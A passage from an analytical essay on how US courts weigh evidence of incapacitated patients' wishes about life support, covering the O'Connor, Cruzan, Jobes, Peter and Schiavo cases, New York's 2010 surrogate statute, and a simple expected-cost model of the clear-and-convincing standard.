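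The trial judge found this evidence clear and convincing, and three of the five judges on the first appeal agreed. Mangano emphasised that O'Connor had refused "any" life support. Brown dissented in *In re Westchester County Medical Center*. He accepted that her remarks might not have been casual, but she had made them soon after a bereavement or her own illness, and he thought they might have expressed fear more than a decision. He also noted that her daughters had let the hospital feed her intravenously for about a month without objecting. He contrasted her with Daniel Delio, whose wife had won an earlier case about a feeding tube. Delio had made his wife promise to stop doctors from keeping him alive artificially in a coma, and had specifically condemned artificially feeding people in a vegetative state.

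In October 1988 the Court of Appeals ruled five to two for the hospital. Wachtler, now Chief Judge, wrote for four judges. Hancock agreed with the result but disliked the rule. Simons (1988) dissented in *In re Westchester County Medical Center*, and Alexander joined him. Across the three courts, six judges thought the evidence was clear and convincing and seven thought it was not.

| | Brother Fox | Mary O'Connor |
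|---|---|---|
| Occasion | Formal discussions of the Quinlan case in a religious community, then a remark to a priest of his order | Conversations with her daughters and a colleague, mostly after illness or death in their families, and after her own heart failure |
| Repetition | At least twice in about three years | At least five times in seventeen years |
| Recency | Within about two months of his collapse | About seven months before her first stroke, and three and a half years before the hearing |
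| Specificity | No extraordinary measures for someone in Quinlan's condition | No life support of any sort if she could not care for herself; nothing about feeding |
| Match with the later condition | Almost exact: vegetative state, on a respirator | Partial: demented and unable to swallow, but conscious and not terminally ill |

O'Connor repeated her wishes more often than Fox did and had more experience of serious illness. The evidence of Fox's wishes is stronger mainly because he spoke about a particular patient, Quinlan, and then happened to fall into the same condition. He had thought the question through, but his views on her respirator would have proved much less if a stroke had left him awake and unable to swallow. Someone else's illness prompted his statement, as it did O'Connor's, so that alone cannot make a remark casual.

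### A firm and settled commitment

Wachtler wanted to know what O'Connor would say if someone could ask her that day. Her family had to prove that she "held a firm and settled commitment to the termination of life supports" in circumstances like the present ones. Judges should consider how persistently and seriously she had spoken and what the surrounding circumstances suggested, and be satisfied that she was unlikely to have changed her mind. These factors resemble those Schreiber listed in *Conroy*. But in New Jersey, a surrogate could still use evidence short of clear proof under the limited-objective test, whereas New York gave such evidence no weight.

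Wachtler preferred a living will or some other writing, because a person who writes down her wishes shows that she is serious and is more likely to announce a change of mind. He did not require one, since that would be unfair to people who cannot easily write down their feelings. But he thought O'Connor's spoken remarks might be no more than immediate reactions to other people's prolonged deaths, and that repeating them did not make them more deliberate. Many people talk like that after watching someone die in agony, and older people almost invariably say that they don't want to be a burden. If courts treated such remarks as refusals, he warned, few nursing-home patients would receive life-sustaining treatment.

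This argument has some merit, because if nearly everyone says they don't want to be a burden, the remark does little to distinguish people who would refuse a feeding tube from those who would accept one. Hughes had argued almost the opposite in *Quinlan*, where he trusted the family's decision partly because most people would make the same choice. Such remarks are good evidence of what people want only if those who make them usually refuse treatment when the time comes, and neither judge cited evidence on whether they do.

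Wachtler's explanation fits some of O'Connor's remarks better than others. She made her broadest refusal after her own stay in hospital, so she was speaking partly from experience, although her stepmother had just died and grief may also have played a part. People who have nursed dying relatives have better reason than most to know what they are refusing. The trial judge had inferred from O'Connor's hospital work and her years of caring for relatives that her view was an informed one, but under Wachtler's approach the same experience became a reason to suspect that she was upset.

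He also compared her condition with the illnesses she had talked about, which were mostly terminal cancers. She was neither dying nor unconscious. Her doctors said she was not in pain, although the hospital's doctor expected death by thirst and starvation to be painful. It was unclear whether she had permanently lost the ability to swallow. Wachtler added that she had depended on full-time care since 1985 and that nobody claimed this had violated her wishes. This is a fair argument against reading her 1967 remark literally, because read that way it covered those years too. The argument is weaker against her later remarks, since spoon-feeding is not life support in the ordinary sense.

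### Simons's dissent

Simons thought the majority had made the right to refuse treatment almost useless to anyone who lost capacity. O'Connor's daughters lost because they could not truthfully say that she had foreseen her condition and chosen to die in it without artificial feeding. He argued that hardly anyone could pass such a test, because people cannot foresee what will happen to them or know which treatments will be available. Even O'Connor's doctor had not decided how he would feed her if the hospital won.

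Wachtler denied that a patient had to name a precise condition and treatment. He thought it relevant whether the illness and treatment she had in mind were "qualitatively different" from the ones she now faced, but only as one factor among several. Simons replied that nobody could apply this distinction. He asked whether brain damage from an accident is qualitatively different from the same damage caused by disease, and whether a tube through the nose is different from one that surgeons place in the stomach. Doctors could not even agree on whether a respirator was ordinary or extraordinary treatment. He expected them to fear acting without a court's approval, and he expected judges to interpret patients' remarks as they would a statute or a contract, filling the gaps with their own values.

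Simons also thought that the majority had ignored the way people talk. O'Connor had told two nurses and a hospital colleague, in the only terms she knew, that she cared about not burdening others and about dying with dignity, and they had understood what she meant. He thought a living will would not have solved the problem, because nobody doubted that she had made the remarks. The majority found them too general, and a living will can be just as general.

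The trial judge had heard the witnesses and concluded that O'Connor's consistency over the years showed careful thought, and an appeal court had upheld that finding. Simons objected in part because the Court of Appeals decides questions of law, so he did not think it could draw the opposite inference. Wachtler answered that whether evidence is clear and convincing is itself a question of law. Simons suspected that the majority had made its own substituted judgment about what was good for O'Connor. He would have preferred New York to adopt substituted judgment openly, with rules that families could use.

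Wachtler replied that a court should not choose for a patient. If her words do not cover the situation, any answer comes from the judge or the family, and he thought a court should then err on the side of life. But his own rule still involves guessing. Hancock pointed out that nobody can know what an incapacitated patient would want today, so a court can at best make "a calculated guess". Strong evidence makes the guess safer, but even Brother Fox might have changed his mind in his last weeks.

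The court had to guess whether "any sort" of life support, in O'Connor's remarks, included a feeding tube. Simons's view that it did is more convincing, because people say "any" to avoid making a list, and O'Connor had worked in a hospital for twenty years. The court also had to guess whether she meant to refuse treatment while she was awake, comfortable and able to answer "fine" when a doctor asked how she felt. Her remarks about machinery and people who would not get better leave that uncertain, so Wachtler's caution is easier to defend here.

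The judges disagreed even about how conscious O'Connor was. Wachtler wrote that she could carry on limited conversations, and her daughters' expert had found her speaking in sentences of two or three words. Simons stressed that she said little beyond her name and "okay", that neither doctor was sure she understood the questions, and that her daughters visited daily and never got a response. Hancock noticed that both opinions examined her condition at length, although under New York's rule only her past statements should have mattered. He suspected that judges in other cases were also considering patients' interests without admitting it.

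Hancock would have approved the tube under any reasonable rule, because O'Connor was awake and in no pain and the procedure was simple. New Jersey's objective tests would not have helped her daughters either, since both required pain. The dissent's criticism of the majority's rule is therefore more persuasive than its argument about O'Connor herself. Under that rule, doctors would have had to keep a permanently unconscious woman on a respirator if she had never talked about such treatment, even if everyone who knew her was sure she would have hated it.

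### What the 2010 statute changed

In 2010 New York's legislature passed the Family Health Care Decisions Act, which lets a surrogate decide for a patient who lacks capacity even if the patient never made her wishes clear. The Act's central section, *Health care decisions for adult patients by surrogates* (New York State Senate, 2020), ranks the people who may act, starting with a court-appointed guardian. The surrogate follows the patient's wishes if they are reasonably known, and otherwise her best interests. Remarks like O'Connor's can therefore guide a daughter's decision even if they don't prove a firm and settled commitment.

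Refusals of life-sustaining treatment must also meet requirements about the patient's medical condition. According to *N.Y. Pub. Health Law § 2994-d*, a summary by HealthInfoLaw, a surrogate may refuse such treatment if it would be an extraordinary burden to a patient who is permanently unconscious or likely to die within six months whether or not she is treated. The Act also allows refusal for a patient with an irreversible or incurable condition if treatment would be inhumane or extraordinarily burdensome. As in *Conroy*, facts about the patient's condition partly replace proof of her wishes, but New York's test does not require pain.

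This helps a patient like Karen Quinlan even if she never mentioned respirators. O'Connor's daughters might still have struggled. Their mother was conscious, and doctors thought a tube could keep her alive for months or years, so the daughters would probably have needed the second ground. The hospital's doctor expected only brief discomfort when he inserted the tube, but the daughters could have used their mother's remarks to argue that lasting dependence was an extraordinary burden to a woman who had dreaded it since 1967.

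SeniorLaw's *New York's Family Health Care Decisions Act* describes the Act as covering patients in hospitals and residential care facilities who have not signed a health care proxy, the form that appoints an agent. It also notes that a surrogate has less authority than an agent. Outside the settings the Act covers, the rule from *O'Connor* presumably still applies. The text in FindLaw's *Determination of incapacity* (2026) requires a second practitioner to agree that the patient still lacks capacity if a surrogate decides to end life-sustaining treatment some time after the first finding of incapacity.

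New York's governor signed the Medical Aid in Dying Act in February 2026, but it does not apply to these patients. Garfunkel Wild's *New York Adopts Medical Aid in Dying* explains that the act covers only terminally ill adults who can make informed decisions about their own care.

A separate statute governs proposals to end life-sustaining treatment for people with intellectual or developmental disabilities, such as John Storar. In April 2025 the New York State Bar Association (2025) approved a report that recommended bringing these patients under the 2010 Act. A bill to do this was before a state Assembly committee in January 2026, according to BillTrack50's *NY A08648* (2025).

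## Nancy Cruzan: why a state may demand clear and convincing evidence

A month after New York's Court of Appeals ruled against Mary O'Connor's daughters, Missouri's highest court applied a similar rule to the parents of Nancy Cruzan. The Cruzans took the case to the U.S. Supreme Court, which had never considered whether the Constitution protects seriously ill patients from unwanted life support. The justices had to decide how much proof of a patient's wishes a state may demand before letting the family stop treatment.

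### The accident and the testimony

Early on 11 January 1983, Cruzan lost control of her car in Jasper County, Missouri. According to the Supreme Court of Missouri's *Cruzan by Cruzan v. Harmon* (1988), a state trooper found her face down in a ditch with no heartbeat or breathing. Paramedics revived her, but her brain had probably gone without oxygen for 12 to 14 minutes, and about six minutes is enough to cause permanent damage. Within a month, while recovery still seemed possible, surgeons implanted a feeding tube in her stomach with her then-husband's consent. She never regained consciousness. She breathed without a machine and was not dying, and medical experts thought she could live another thirty years.

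Her parents, Lester and Joyce Cruzan, became her guardians in 1984 and later asked the state hospital caring for her to stop the feeding. Missouri was paying for her care, so they would not gain financially from her death. When the hospital refused to act without a court order, they asked Charles Teel, a judge in Jasper County, for one.

Their main witness was Athena Comer, who had worked with Cruzan and shared a home with her for several months. Brennan set out her testimony in his U.S. Supreme Court dissent. About a year before the accident, the two women had talked about Comer's sister, who had fallen ill suddenly and died overnight. Had the sister survived, she would have been in a vegetative state. Cruzan said that she would not want to live like that if she couldn't be at least "half way" normal and do things for herself. Comer described the conversation as very serious and said it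 lasted about half an hour without interruption. She also recalled that Cruzan hoped her family knew how she felt, because she understood that the decision usually fell to the family.

Cruzan's sister Christy described two conversations from about six months earlier. After a niece was stillborn with severe damage, Cruzan said that perhaps the baby had been spared "the possible life of mere existence". A month later their grandmother died after a long struggle with heart disease, and Cruzan thought it better that doctors had not kept bringing her back from the point of death. Both remarks were about other people, so they are weaker evidence of Cruzan's choice than what she told Comer. But of the three remarks, only the one about her grandmother concerned medical treatment.

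Christy, Joyce Cruzan and another friend also told the court they were sure Nancy would want the feeding to stop. Joyce said that if anyone else in the family had been lying there, Nancy would have been doing for them what they were trying to do for her. This is Joyce's opinion of her daughter's character, not a report of anything Nancy said, but a mother may know a good deal that her daughter never put into words.

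Teel ruled for the parents in July 1988. He called the conversation with Comer "somewhat serious" and wrote that it "suggests" Cruzan would not want the feeding to continue. He applied the clear and convincing standard to her medical condition, but he did not say that the evidence of her wishes met it.

### Why Missouri's highest court rejected the testimony

In November the Supreme Court of Missouri reversed Teel's decision, four to three. Robertson, writing for the majority, held that Cruzan's statements were unreliable evidence of her intent. He relied partly on *Jobes*, a New Jersey case from the year before, for the principle that informal reactions to other people's illnesses are not clear proof of what a patient wants. He also compared refusing treatment with consenting to it. Valid consent requires understanding a treatment's risks and benefits, and Robertson thought nobody could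 properly weigh these for a condition they were only imagining.

The New Jersey judges had described Nancy Jobes's remarks as remote, general, spontaneous and casual, and Robertson thought Cruzan's were similar. "General" is fair, since Cruzan named no treatment. "Casual" is harder to defend, because she and Comer talked seriously for half an hour about a death in Comer's family. Their conversation was also not very remote, since it took place a year before the accident. Robertson mentioned neither its length nor the sister's testimony. In his summary, Comer's evidence was that Cruzan "would not want to continue her present existence without hope as it is". Cruzan can't have said this before she was injured. Teel's judgment uses nearly the same words to state his own inference from her way of life and her remarks to family and friends.

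The argument from informed consent would also discredit living wills, because if nobody can make an informed decision about a hypothetical illness, a signed living will is no better than a remark to a housemate. Yet Robertson was willing to let a surrogate act if the formalities of Missouri's living-will statute had been met or if there was clear and convincing evidence of the patient's wishes. The statute would not have helped Cruzan. It took effect after her accident, covered only patients who would die shortly with or without treatment, and did not let them use its form to refuse food and water.

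Robertson also gave reasons for his decision that did not depend on the testimony. He called the state's interest in life "unqualified" and thought tube feeding was no burden to a woman who did not respond to it. He admitted that nearly all courts elsewhere had found a way to let treatment end.

Blackmar dissented and put little weight on what Cruzan had said. He thought the people closest to her could best judge her interests. He argued that Missouri could hardly claim that preserving life was an absolute value when it had the death penalty and did not pay for everyone's lifesaving care. He recalled a respected judge who had needed extraordinary treatment. The hospital wanted a huge deposit in advance, and the state had not offered to help.

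### What the U.S. Supreme Court held

In June 1990 the U.S. Supreme Court upheld Missouri's decision by five votes to four. Rehnquist, writing for the majority, held that a state may require clear and convincing evidence of the patient's wishes when a guardian wants to stop feeding someone in a persistent vegetative state. The Constitution permits this requirement but does not oblige any state to adopt it, which is why the LSU Law Center describes the ruling as intrinsically limited. Other states remained free to trust families, accept weaker evidence or use tests like those in *Conroy*.

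Rehnquist assumed, without deciding, that a person with capacity has a constitutional right to refuse lifesaving food and water. Cruzan could not exercise such a right herself, and he thought Missouri could take precautions to make sure that a surrogate acting for her followed her wishes. Her parents argued that the state had to accept the judgment of a close and loving family even without substantial proof of her views. Rehnquist replied that the Constitution did not require a state to defer to anyone except the patient, though her parents would surely qualify if it did.

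Rehnquist spent little time on the testimony itself. He noted that Cruzan's remarks about not wanting to live as a "vegetable" did not specifically address stopping treatment or feeding, and that Teel had not applied the strict standard. He concluded only that Missouri's court had not violated the Constitution by finding the evidence insufficient, and did not say that he would have rejected it as the trial judge.

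### The Court's reasons

Rehnquist started from the state's interest in preserving life, which he considered undeniable. He pointed out that every state treats homicide as a serious crime and that most punish assisting a suicide. In his view, a state may also protect a particular person's life without judging its quality. He added that the choice between life and death is so personal that a state can insist on strong evidence that the choice is really the patient's.

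A surrogate might also abuse the power to decide. Some patients have no loved ones to act for them, and some relatives will not protect the patient. Even devoted relatives may not want to watch the patient go on living a life they find hopeless or degrading. Rehnquist called this feeling "not at all ignoble" but "not entirely disinterested, either". He did not suspect the Cruzans of anything, but Missouri's rule had to work for other families too.

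Another concern was that the hearing might not have two opposing sides, which courts usually rely on to test each other's evidence. In cases like this one, the judge appoints a guardian ad litem, a lawyer who represents the patient's interests, but that lawyer may agree with the family. Cruzan's did. He told Missouri's highest court that he basically supported the judgment he was appealing, but thought a question so new to the state should go to its highest court. Cruzan's parents faced a real opponent only because she was in a state hospital. Rehnquist thought that in a private hospital there might often be nobody to argue the other side.

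Rehnquist's last main reason was that if Missouri wrongly stopped the feeding, the mistake could never be corrected. If the state wrongly continued it, medicine might advance, the law might change, or new evidence of what Cruzan wanted might emerge. She might also die unexpectedly, which would at least end the unwanted treatment. Rehnquist therefore concluded that the state could place more of the risk of error on those who wanted treatment to end. He conceded that the rule might have frustrated Cruzan's "not-fully-expressed" wishes, but did not think the Constitution required general rules to work perfectly.

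### The cost of each mistake

The argument about error is easier to examine as a formula. Let p be the probability that the patient would refuse the treatment, W the harm of withdrawing treatment from a patient who would have wanted it, and K the harm of continuing it for a patient who would have refused it.

If doctors withdraw treatment, they make a mistake with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p)W. If they continue, they make a mistake with probability p, and the expected cost is pK. Withdrawal has the lower expected cost when pK is greater than (1 − p)W, which is the same as

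p > W / (W + K)

| Cost of the two mistakes | p must exceed | Share of withdrawals that would be wrong at the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| W = K | 0.5 | 1 in 2 |
| W = 3K | 0.75 | 1 in 4 |
| W = 9K | 0.9 | 1 in 10 |

These numbers are only illustrative, because none of the justices quantified how bad either mistake is or said what probability counts as clear and convincing. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the formula gives the ordinary civil standard. For the ten families in the earlier example, whose evidence made it 60 per cent likely that the patient would have refused treatment, denying every request is the better policy only if W is more than one and a half times K.

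Rehnquist's point about permanence concerns the ratio of W to K. A mistake that someone may later correct does less harm on average than a permanent one. His worries about selfish relatives and one-sided hearings have more to do with p. If nobody has challenged the witnesses, evidence that seems to make refusal 90 per cent likely may really make it only 75 per cent likely, and a higher threshold gives some protection against this overconfidence.

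If the state's interest in life means that a mistaken death is terrible, W already includes it. But Robertson's word "unqualified" suggests that the state suffers some loss, L, whenever a patient dies, even a patient who would have refused treatment. Withdrawing treatment then causes this loss in every case, in addition to the harm of any mistake, and the threshold rises to (W + L) / (W + K). If W is 3K and L is half of K, the threshold rises from 0.75 to 0.875. If L is as large as K, the threshold reaches 1, and the state overrides patients' choices however strong the evidence of their wishes.

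Scalia, who joined the majority, would have accepted that outcome. He wanted the Court to say that federal judges had no business in this field. Even if a patient's refusal was beyond doubt, he would have let Missouri's citizens decide through their legislature whether to honour it. A state could then in effect make L as large as it liked.

### Brennan's dissent

Brennan, joined by Marshall and Blackmun, argued that a state has no legitimate interest in a person's life, apart from that person's own interest in it, that could outweigh her choice to refuse treatment. He thought Missouri could try to find out accurately what Cruzan wanted, but could not use a rule of evidence to make one answer less likely because it preferred the other.

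Brennan also thought Rehnquist had underestimated K. He wrote in his U.S. Supreme Court dissent that, from the patient's point of view, a mistake in either direction is irrevocable. Wrongly continuing treatment prolongs her degraded existence and her family's suffering, and it distorts how people remember her. If a court later grants her wish, it cannot undo the years in between. Brennan considered the discovery of new evidence "more hypothetical than plausible". He also rejected a possible cure as a reason for a higher threshold, because the patient would have considered the chance of recovery herself. In the formula, a realistic hope of recovery lowers p, so a court that also uses it to lower K counts it twice. Cruzan had no such hope, because she had lost so much of her brain that apparently only a brain transplant could have restored consciousness.

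Brennan is persuasive about the lost years and about double counting. But two irrevocable losses need not be equally bad. If Cruzan would have wanted to live, withdrawal would take everything that remained of her life. If she would have refused, continued feeding would violate her wishes while she was unaware of it. Someone could agree with Brennan that both mistakes are permanent and still think W is several times K.

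Brennan's other main objection was that Missouri required Cruzan's parents to produce clear proof that she had made a specific choice about treatment, but required no proof from those who wanted the feeding to continue. He thought the Missouri court would in practice accept only a living will or something equally formal. Depending on the survey, 9 to 23 per cent of Americans had left written instructions. Many of the others had presumably never thought about writing any, or disliked thinking about it. Under Missouri's own living-will statute, courts should not infer anything about a person's wishes from the lack of a document.

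A judge who ignores all evidence short of formal proof is no longer estimating p. Brennan cited a 1988 Colorado poll in which 85 per cent of respondents said they would not want artificial feeding if they became permanently unconscious. If a judge takes 0.85 as her starting estimate for a patient she knows nothing about, that estimate is already above the threshold for W = 3K. Suppose also that people who would refuse a feeding tube are twice as likely as people who would accept one to talk the way Cruzan talked to Comer. Her remarks then raise p to about 0.92, above even the highest threshold in the table.

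The factor of two is invented, and healthy people's answers to a pollster may not be a good guide to what they would want. It is also debatable whether other people's preferences should count at all; Schreiber thought they were irrelevant under the subjective test in *Conroy*. The calculation does show that a judge's starting assumption can matter more than the remark. The same conversation proves very little to a judge who assumes that every patient wants treatment.

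Rehnquist and Brennan also disagreed about the purpose of the strict standard. In earlier cases, including *Addington*, it had protected individuals against a government that wanted to take away their liberty. Brennan complained that Missouri was using it to stop a woman from exercising a right. Rehnquist answered that the state was defending her interest in life, which deserved no less protection just because a government was defending it. Whether the standard protected or obstructed Cruzan depended on what she wanted, and both descriptions leave out the uncertainty about her wishes that caused the case.

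Brennan had a better remedy for one-sided hearings, which was to appoint a guardian ad litem to look for friends, clergy and doctors who knew the patient and to investigate conflicts of interest. This produces more evidence, whereas a higher standard of proof only discounts the evidence the family has brought. In Cruzan's case, the guardian ad litem had concluded her wishes were clear, and Brennan thought the guardian agreed with her family because there was no genuine dispute.

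Brennan also argued that a rule meant to keep patients on treatment could cause other patients to die, a harm the formula leaves out. Doctors often start treatment when recovery is unlikely, on the assumption that they can stop if it fails. If stopping requires proof that most families do not have, relatives and doctors may hesitate to start, and some patients who would have recovered will die. Cruzan's own feeding tube was inserted in the hope that she would recover. Brennan gave no figures for how often such hesitation leads to deaths.

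### Stevens and the patient's interests

Stevens, dissenting separately, thought the Court should have paid more attention to Cruzan's interests and less to what she had once said. He stressed that nobody in the case disputed that ending the feeding would be best for her. He objected that Missouri's rule protected only people who had the foresight to state their wishes unambiguously. It did not protect children, young people hurt in accidents, or the many old people who never decide or never explain what they want.

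Stevens disputed the majority's view of W. The majority treated a mistaken withdrawal as a very great harm to any patient. Stevens thought the harm depended on what this patient could still gain from being alive, and a permanently unconscious woman could experience nothing. If W for such a patient is only a third of K, the threshold falls to 0.25, and a court could let her family stop treatment on modest evidence of her wishes.

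Some people, often for religious reasons, want doctors to keep them alive even if they will never wake up. Withdrawing treatment would wrong them even though they could not feel it. Stevens can't easily dismiss this objection, because an unconscious patient can't feel the harm of unwanted feeding either. If past wishes make that feeding a serious wrong, they can make an unwanted death a serious wrong too. His argument works best for patients who, like Cruzan, left no sign of wanting to be kept alive.

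### Justice O'Connor and appointed surrogates

Justice Sandra Day O'Connor cast one of the five votes the majority needed, but she wrote a concurrence to limit what the ruling meant. She stated that the Constitution protects a person's decision to refuse medical treatment, including artificial food and water, whereas Rehnquist had only assumed that it does.

Justice O'Connor was concerned that few people leave explicit instructions. In a 1988 survey, 56 per cent of respondents had told their families what they would want in an irreversible coma, but only 15 per cent had signed a living will. She thought that states that considered only explicit instructions would often fail to do what patients wanted. She suggested that states should also respect a patient's appointment of someone to make decisions for them, and thought the Constitution might well require this, a question Rehnquist had expressly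 left open. The LSU Law Center notes that the two opinions together imply that a surrogate chosen by the patient could have more authority than a guardian chosen by a court.

Her proposal leaves W and K unchanged but replaces p with the probability that the patient really appointed this person. A signed and witnessed form can usually settle that, so nobody needs to reconstruct what the patient would have said about a feeding tube. The agent may still get it wrong, but the patient chose to take that risk. Cruzan had signed no such form. The closest she came was her comment to Comer that these decisions usually fell to the family, which suggests that she expected her own family to decide.

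### New witnesses

After the ruling, the Cruzans had more evidence and asked Teel for another hearing. In the Southeast Missourian's *Nancy Cruzan's sister discusses long court battle*, Christy said that this evidence could not be admitted during the appeals and that the state withdrew from the case before the new hearing. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Feeding Tube Is Removed From Right-to-Die Patient*, the new testimony came from friends of Cruzan who had not appeared the first time. They testified that she had indicated she would not want to be force-fed or kept alive by machines, according to another Los Angeles Times report (1990).

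This addressed the gap that Rehnquist had noticed, because the earlier remarks had not mentioned stopping treatment or feeding. Her doctor, James Davis, also no longer thought the feeding should continue. Asked to imagine himself in her position, he said it would be "a living hell". His answer is poor evidence of her wishes, and it is hard to reconcile with the finding that she was oblivious to her surroundings, although Teel had left open the possibility that she felt some pain.

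On 14 December 1990 Teel authorised Cruzan's parents to have her feeding stopped. *Judge clears way to let crash victim die* (Deseret News, 1990) reports that this time he found clear and convincing evidence that she would have wanted to end it if she had been mentally able to decide. The tube came out the same day (Los Angeles Times, 1990). Protesters asked various courts to order the feeding resumed, and *3rd Court Upholds Right to Die* (Los Angeles Times) reports five such petitions in one week, all unsuccessful. Cruzan died on 26 December.

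Brennan had dismissed the discovery of new evidence as implausible, but new evidence emerged within six months. Rehnquist was right that a decision to continue treatment can be corrected. But nearly two and a half years had passed since Teel's first order, and if his second finding was correct, Cruzan had spent that time receiving treatment she would have refused, which the correction could not undo.

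Cruzan made all her statements before January 1983, so the two hearings differed in who came to court to repeat them. In 1988 her parents, their lawyers and a sympathetic guardian ad litem did not call these friends to testify, even though the guardian ad litem's job was to find such people. A patient whose case never reached the newspapers, or who had as few friends as Claire Conroy, might have held the same views and never had a second set of witnesses. A court's finding of insufficient evidence may therefore reflect how well people searched more than what the patient wanted.

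The second hearing also had the weakness that Rehnquist had warned about, because nobody tested the better evidence the family had found to meet the strict standard. With the state gone, no party had a reason to question the new witnesses closely or to look for anyone who remembered Cruzan saying something different. The friends were recalling conversations from at least eight years before, after the U.S. Supreme Court had publicly explained what the first testimony lacked. Nothing suggests they were dishonest, and their memories fit well with Comer's account. But people can unintentionally make a vague memory more specific once they know which detail matters.

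### How far states still use the standard

The ruling left states to choose their own rules, which already differed. Rehnquist listed courts in Illinois, Connecticut, New York, Maine, New Jersey and Ohio that required clear and convincing proof. Some of these courts considered only what the patient had said, while others accepted more general evidence of what she would have decided. By Brennan's count, New York and Missouri were the only states that had refused to end life support because clear evidence of the patient's earlier wishes was missing.

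It is uncertain how many states still apply the standard in 2026. Rehnquist's list is a poor guide because it includes New York, where the 2010 Act has since loosened the rule in hospitals and nursing homes. In other states, the required standard can depend on whether the patient is conscious and whether she appointed an agent. Florida's courts later required clear and convincing evidence for Terri Schiavo, who was in a vegetative state, and California's required it for Robert Wendland, who was conscious.

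## Jobes, Schiavo and Wendland: similar remarks, different rulings

Nancy Jobes, Terri Schiavo and Robert Wendland each told friends or relatives that they would not want doctors to prolong their lives in certain conditions. None left a known living will, and all three came to depend on a feeding tube. New Jersey's Supreme Court did not consider Jobes's remarks clear proof of her wishes, but let her family stop the feeding anyway. In Florida, a trial judge found clear proof of Schiavo's wishes, and an appeals court agreed. California's Supreme Court ruled that Wendland's wife had not proved his wishes and could not stop his feeding.

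### Nancy Jobes

Jobes was a laboratory technologist and four and a half months pregnant when she had a car accident in March 1980. The fetus died, and during the operation to remove it her brain lost blood and oxygen. She never regained consciousness. Five years later her husband John and her parents asked her nursing home to stop feeding her through a tube into her small intestine. The home refused on moral grounds, so John Jobes went to court. Garibaldi (1987), in *Matter of Jobes*, recorded what four witnesses remembered her saying:

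- In 1971 she told Deborah Holdsworth, a nurse and lifelong friend, that she would not want to live if she were crippled like the children with muscular dystrophy and multiple sclerosis whom Holdsworth looked after.
- In 1975 she told her cousin Cleve Laird that she would not want a cardiac stimulator to keep her alive, as one was then doing for an accident victim. Laird carried a card refusing heroic measures, and she asked where he had got it. His wife sent her one and she thanked them at Christmas, but nobody could find it after the accident.
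- While the Quinlan case was in the news, mostly in 1976 and 1977, she often told her husband that she would not want to live on in Karen Quinlan's circumstances.
- In autumn 1979 she told Donna DeChristofaro, a childhood friend, that it was a shame Quinlan had not died when doctors removed the respirator, because that "wasn't living, it was existing".
- Late that year she told Holdsworth that she would not want a respirator to keep her alive like a patient with a fatal nerve disease whom Holdsworth had described.

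The trial judge found this clear and convincing. Garibaldi disagreed and called the remarks "remote, general, spontaneous, and made in casual circumstances", though she conceded in a footnote that their consistency gave them some force. Her description fits the 1971 remark but is less apt for the 1979 remarks, which Jobes made only months before the accident. The woman Jobes discussed with DeChristofaro was vegetative, breathed without a machine and was fed by tube, almost exactly as Jobes later was. In Brother Fox's case, New York's judges had found a similar match compelling. But Fox had said what he wanted for himself, whereas DeChristofaro remembered Jobes pitying someone else. John Jobes did remember his wife saying she would not want the same for herself, though only in general terms.

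The Public Advocate, a state official who opposed the family, called two experts to cast doubt on testimony like this. Elizabeth Loftus, a memory specialist, warned that the conversations were old and that later events could have changed what the witnesses remembered. Irving Crespi, an opinion research expert, said that a statement of intent is not very useful by itself for predicting behaviour. Crespi's objection would apply even if every witness had perfect recall. Garibaldi did not decide whether courts should admit such expert evidence.

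The family would have lost under the *Conroy* tests, because the two that accept weaker evidence both require pain, and a vegetative patient feels none. Garibaldi held that those two tests don't apply to vegetative patients and went back to *Quinlan*. If such a patient has not made her wishes clear, her close family may make the decision they believe she would have made. They can use her past remarks, her reactions to medical matters, her religious and ethical values and anything else they know about her personality. They don't have to prove to a judge that she would have made that decision. Two independent doctors who know neurology must confirm that she is vegetative and will not recover.

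Garibaldi was much stricter about the diagnosis, for which she required clear and convincing evidence. The nursing home called two neurologists who believed Jobes had responded to commands. Garibaldi preferred the experts who had spent longer with Jobes, and relied especially on David Levy, whom the two most disinterested participants had hired.

### Hilda Peter

The court decided Hilda Peter's case, *Matter of Peter by Johanning* (Garibaldi, 1987), on the same day. According to the opinion, Peter was 65 and had worked for ten years as a hospital secretary. In October 1984 Eberhard Johanning, the close friend she lived with, found her collapsed on their kitchen floor. She was in a persistent vegetative state and could have lived for decades with a feeding tube through her nose.

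The year before, Peter had signed a power of attorney that let Johanning make decisions about her health "as if he were next of kin", but it did not mention ending life support. Johanning said she had told him to refuse it on her behalf, and there were nine other accounts of similar remarks. In the summer of 1984, she had said she would never want life support because she had "seen too much of this at the hospital". Shortly before her collapse, she told a friend of thirty years that she never wanted to live on "a support system or anything like that". Others remembered her rejecting "heroic measures", or saying she would rather be dead than live like a vegetable.

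Garibaldi held that the document, Johanning's statement and the nine accounts together were clear and convincing. Peter's remarks were about as general as Jobes's. None of the remarks Garibaldi quoted mentions a feeding tube, and Schreiber had called the phrase "heroic measures" too vague to be much help. But Peter was older than Jobes, had watched such treatment at work, and had spoken directly about herself to many people, sometimes within months of her collapse.

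The power of attorney makes Johanning's account more believable, since someone who appoints a friend to make her medical decisions has a reason to tell him what she wants. How much it added by itself is hard to say. Handler, who agreed with the result, thought the appointment and the friendship were enough evidence by themselves.

O'Hern, the only dissenter, would have accepted the ombudsman's view that the evidence was insufficient. The ombudsman had at first announced that he was convinced Peter would have refused the tube, and withheld his consent only because he thought *Conroy* let him give it only for patients with about a year to live. O'Hern compared the evidence with that in Claire Conroy's case, but Conroy's nephew could not quote anything she had said about life support.

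### Terri Schiavo

Schiavo was 26 when her heart stopped in February 1990. By 1996, fluid had replaced much of her cerebral cortex. Her husband and guardian, Michael, asked a Florida court in 1998 to authorise ending her tube feeding. Her parents, Robert and Mary Schindler, opposed him. The trial judge, George Greer, ruled for Michael in February 2000.

Altenbernd (2001), in *Guardianship of Schiavo*, upheld that ruling for a state appeals court. He acknowledged that Schiavo had made few statements to friends and family about dying and had put nothing in writing. She was very young and very healthy before her collapse. Her parents had raised her as a Catholic, but she did not attend mass regularly and had no religious adviser who could tell the court what she believed. Michael and his brother Scott testified in support of the petition. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Judge Orders Feeding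 Tube Removed*, Michael's position was that his wife did not want to live through artificial means. Altenbernd concluded that her statements and "other evidence about Theresa" were enough, but he did not quote any of the statements or say what the other evidence was.

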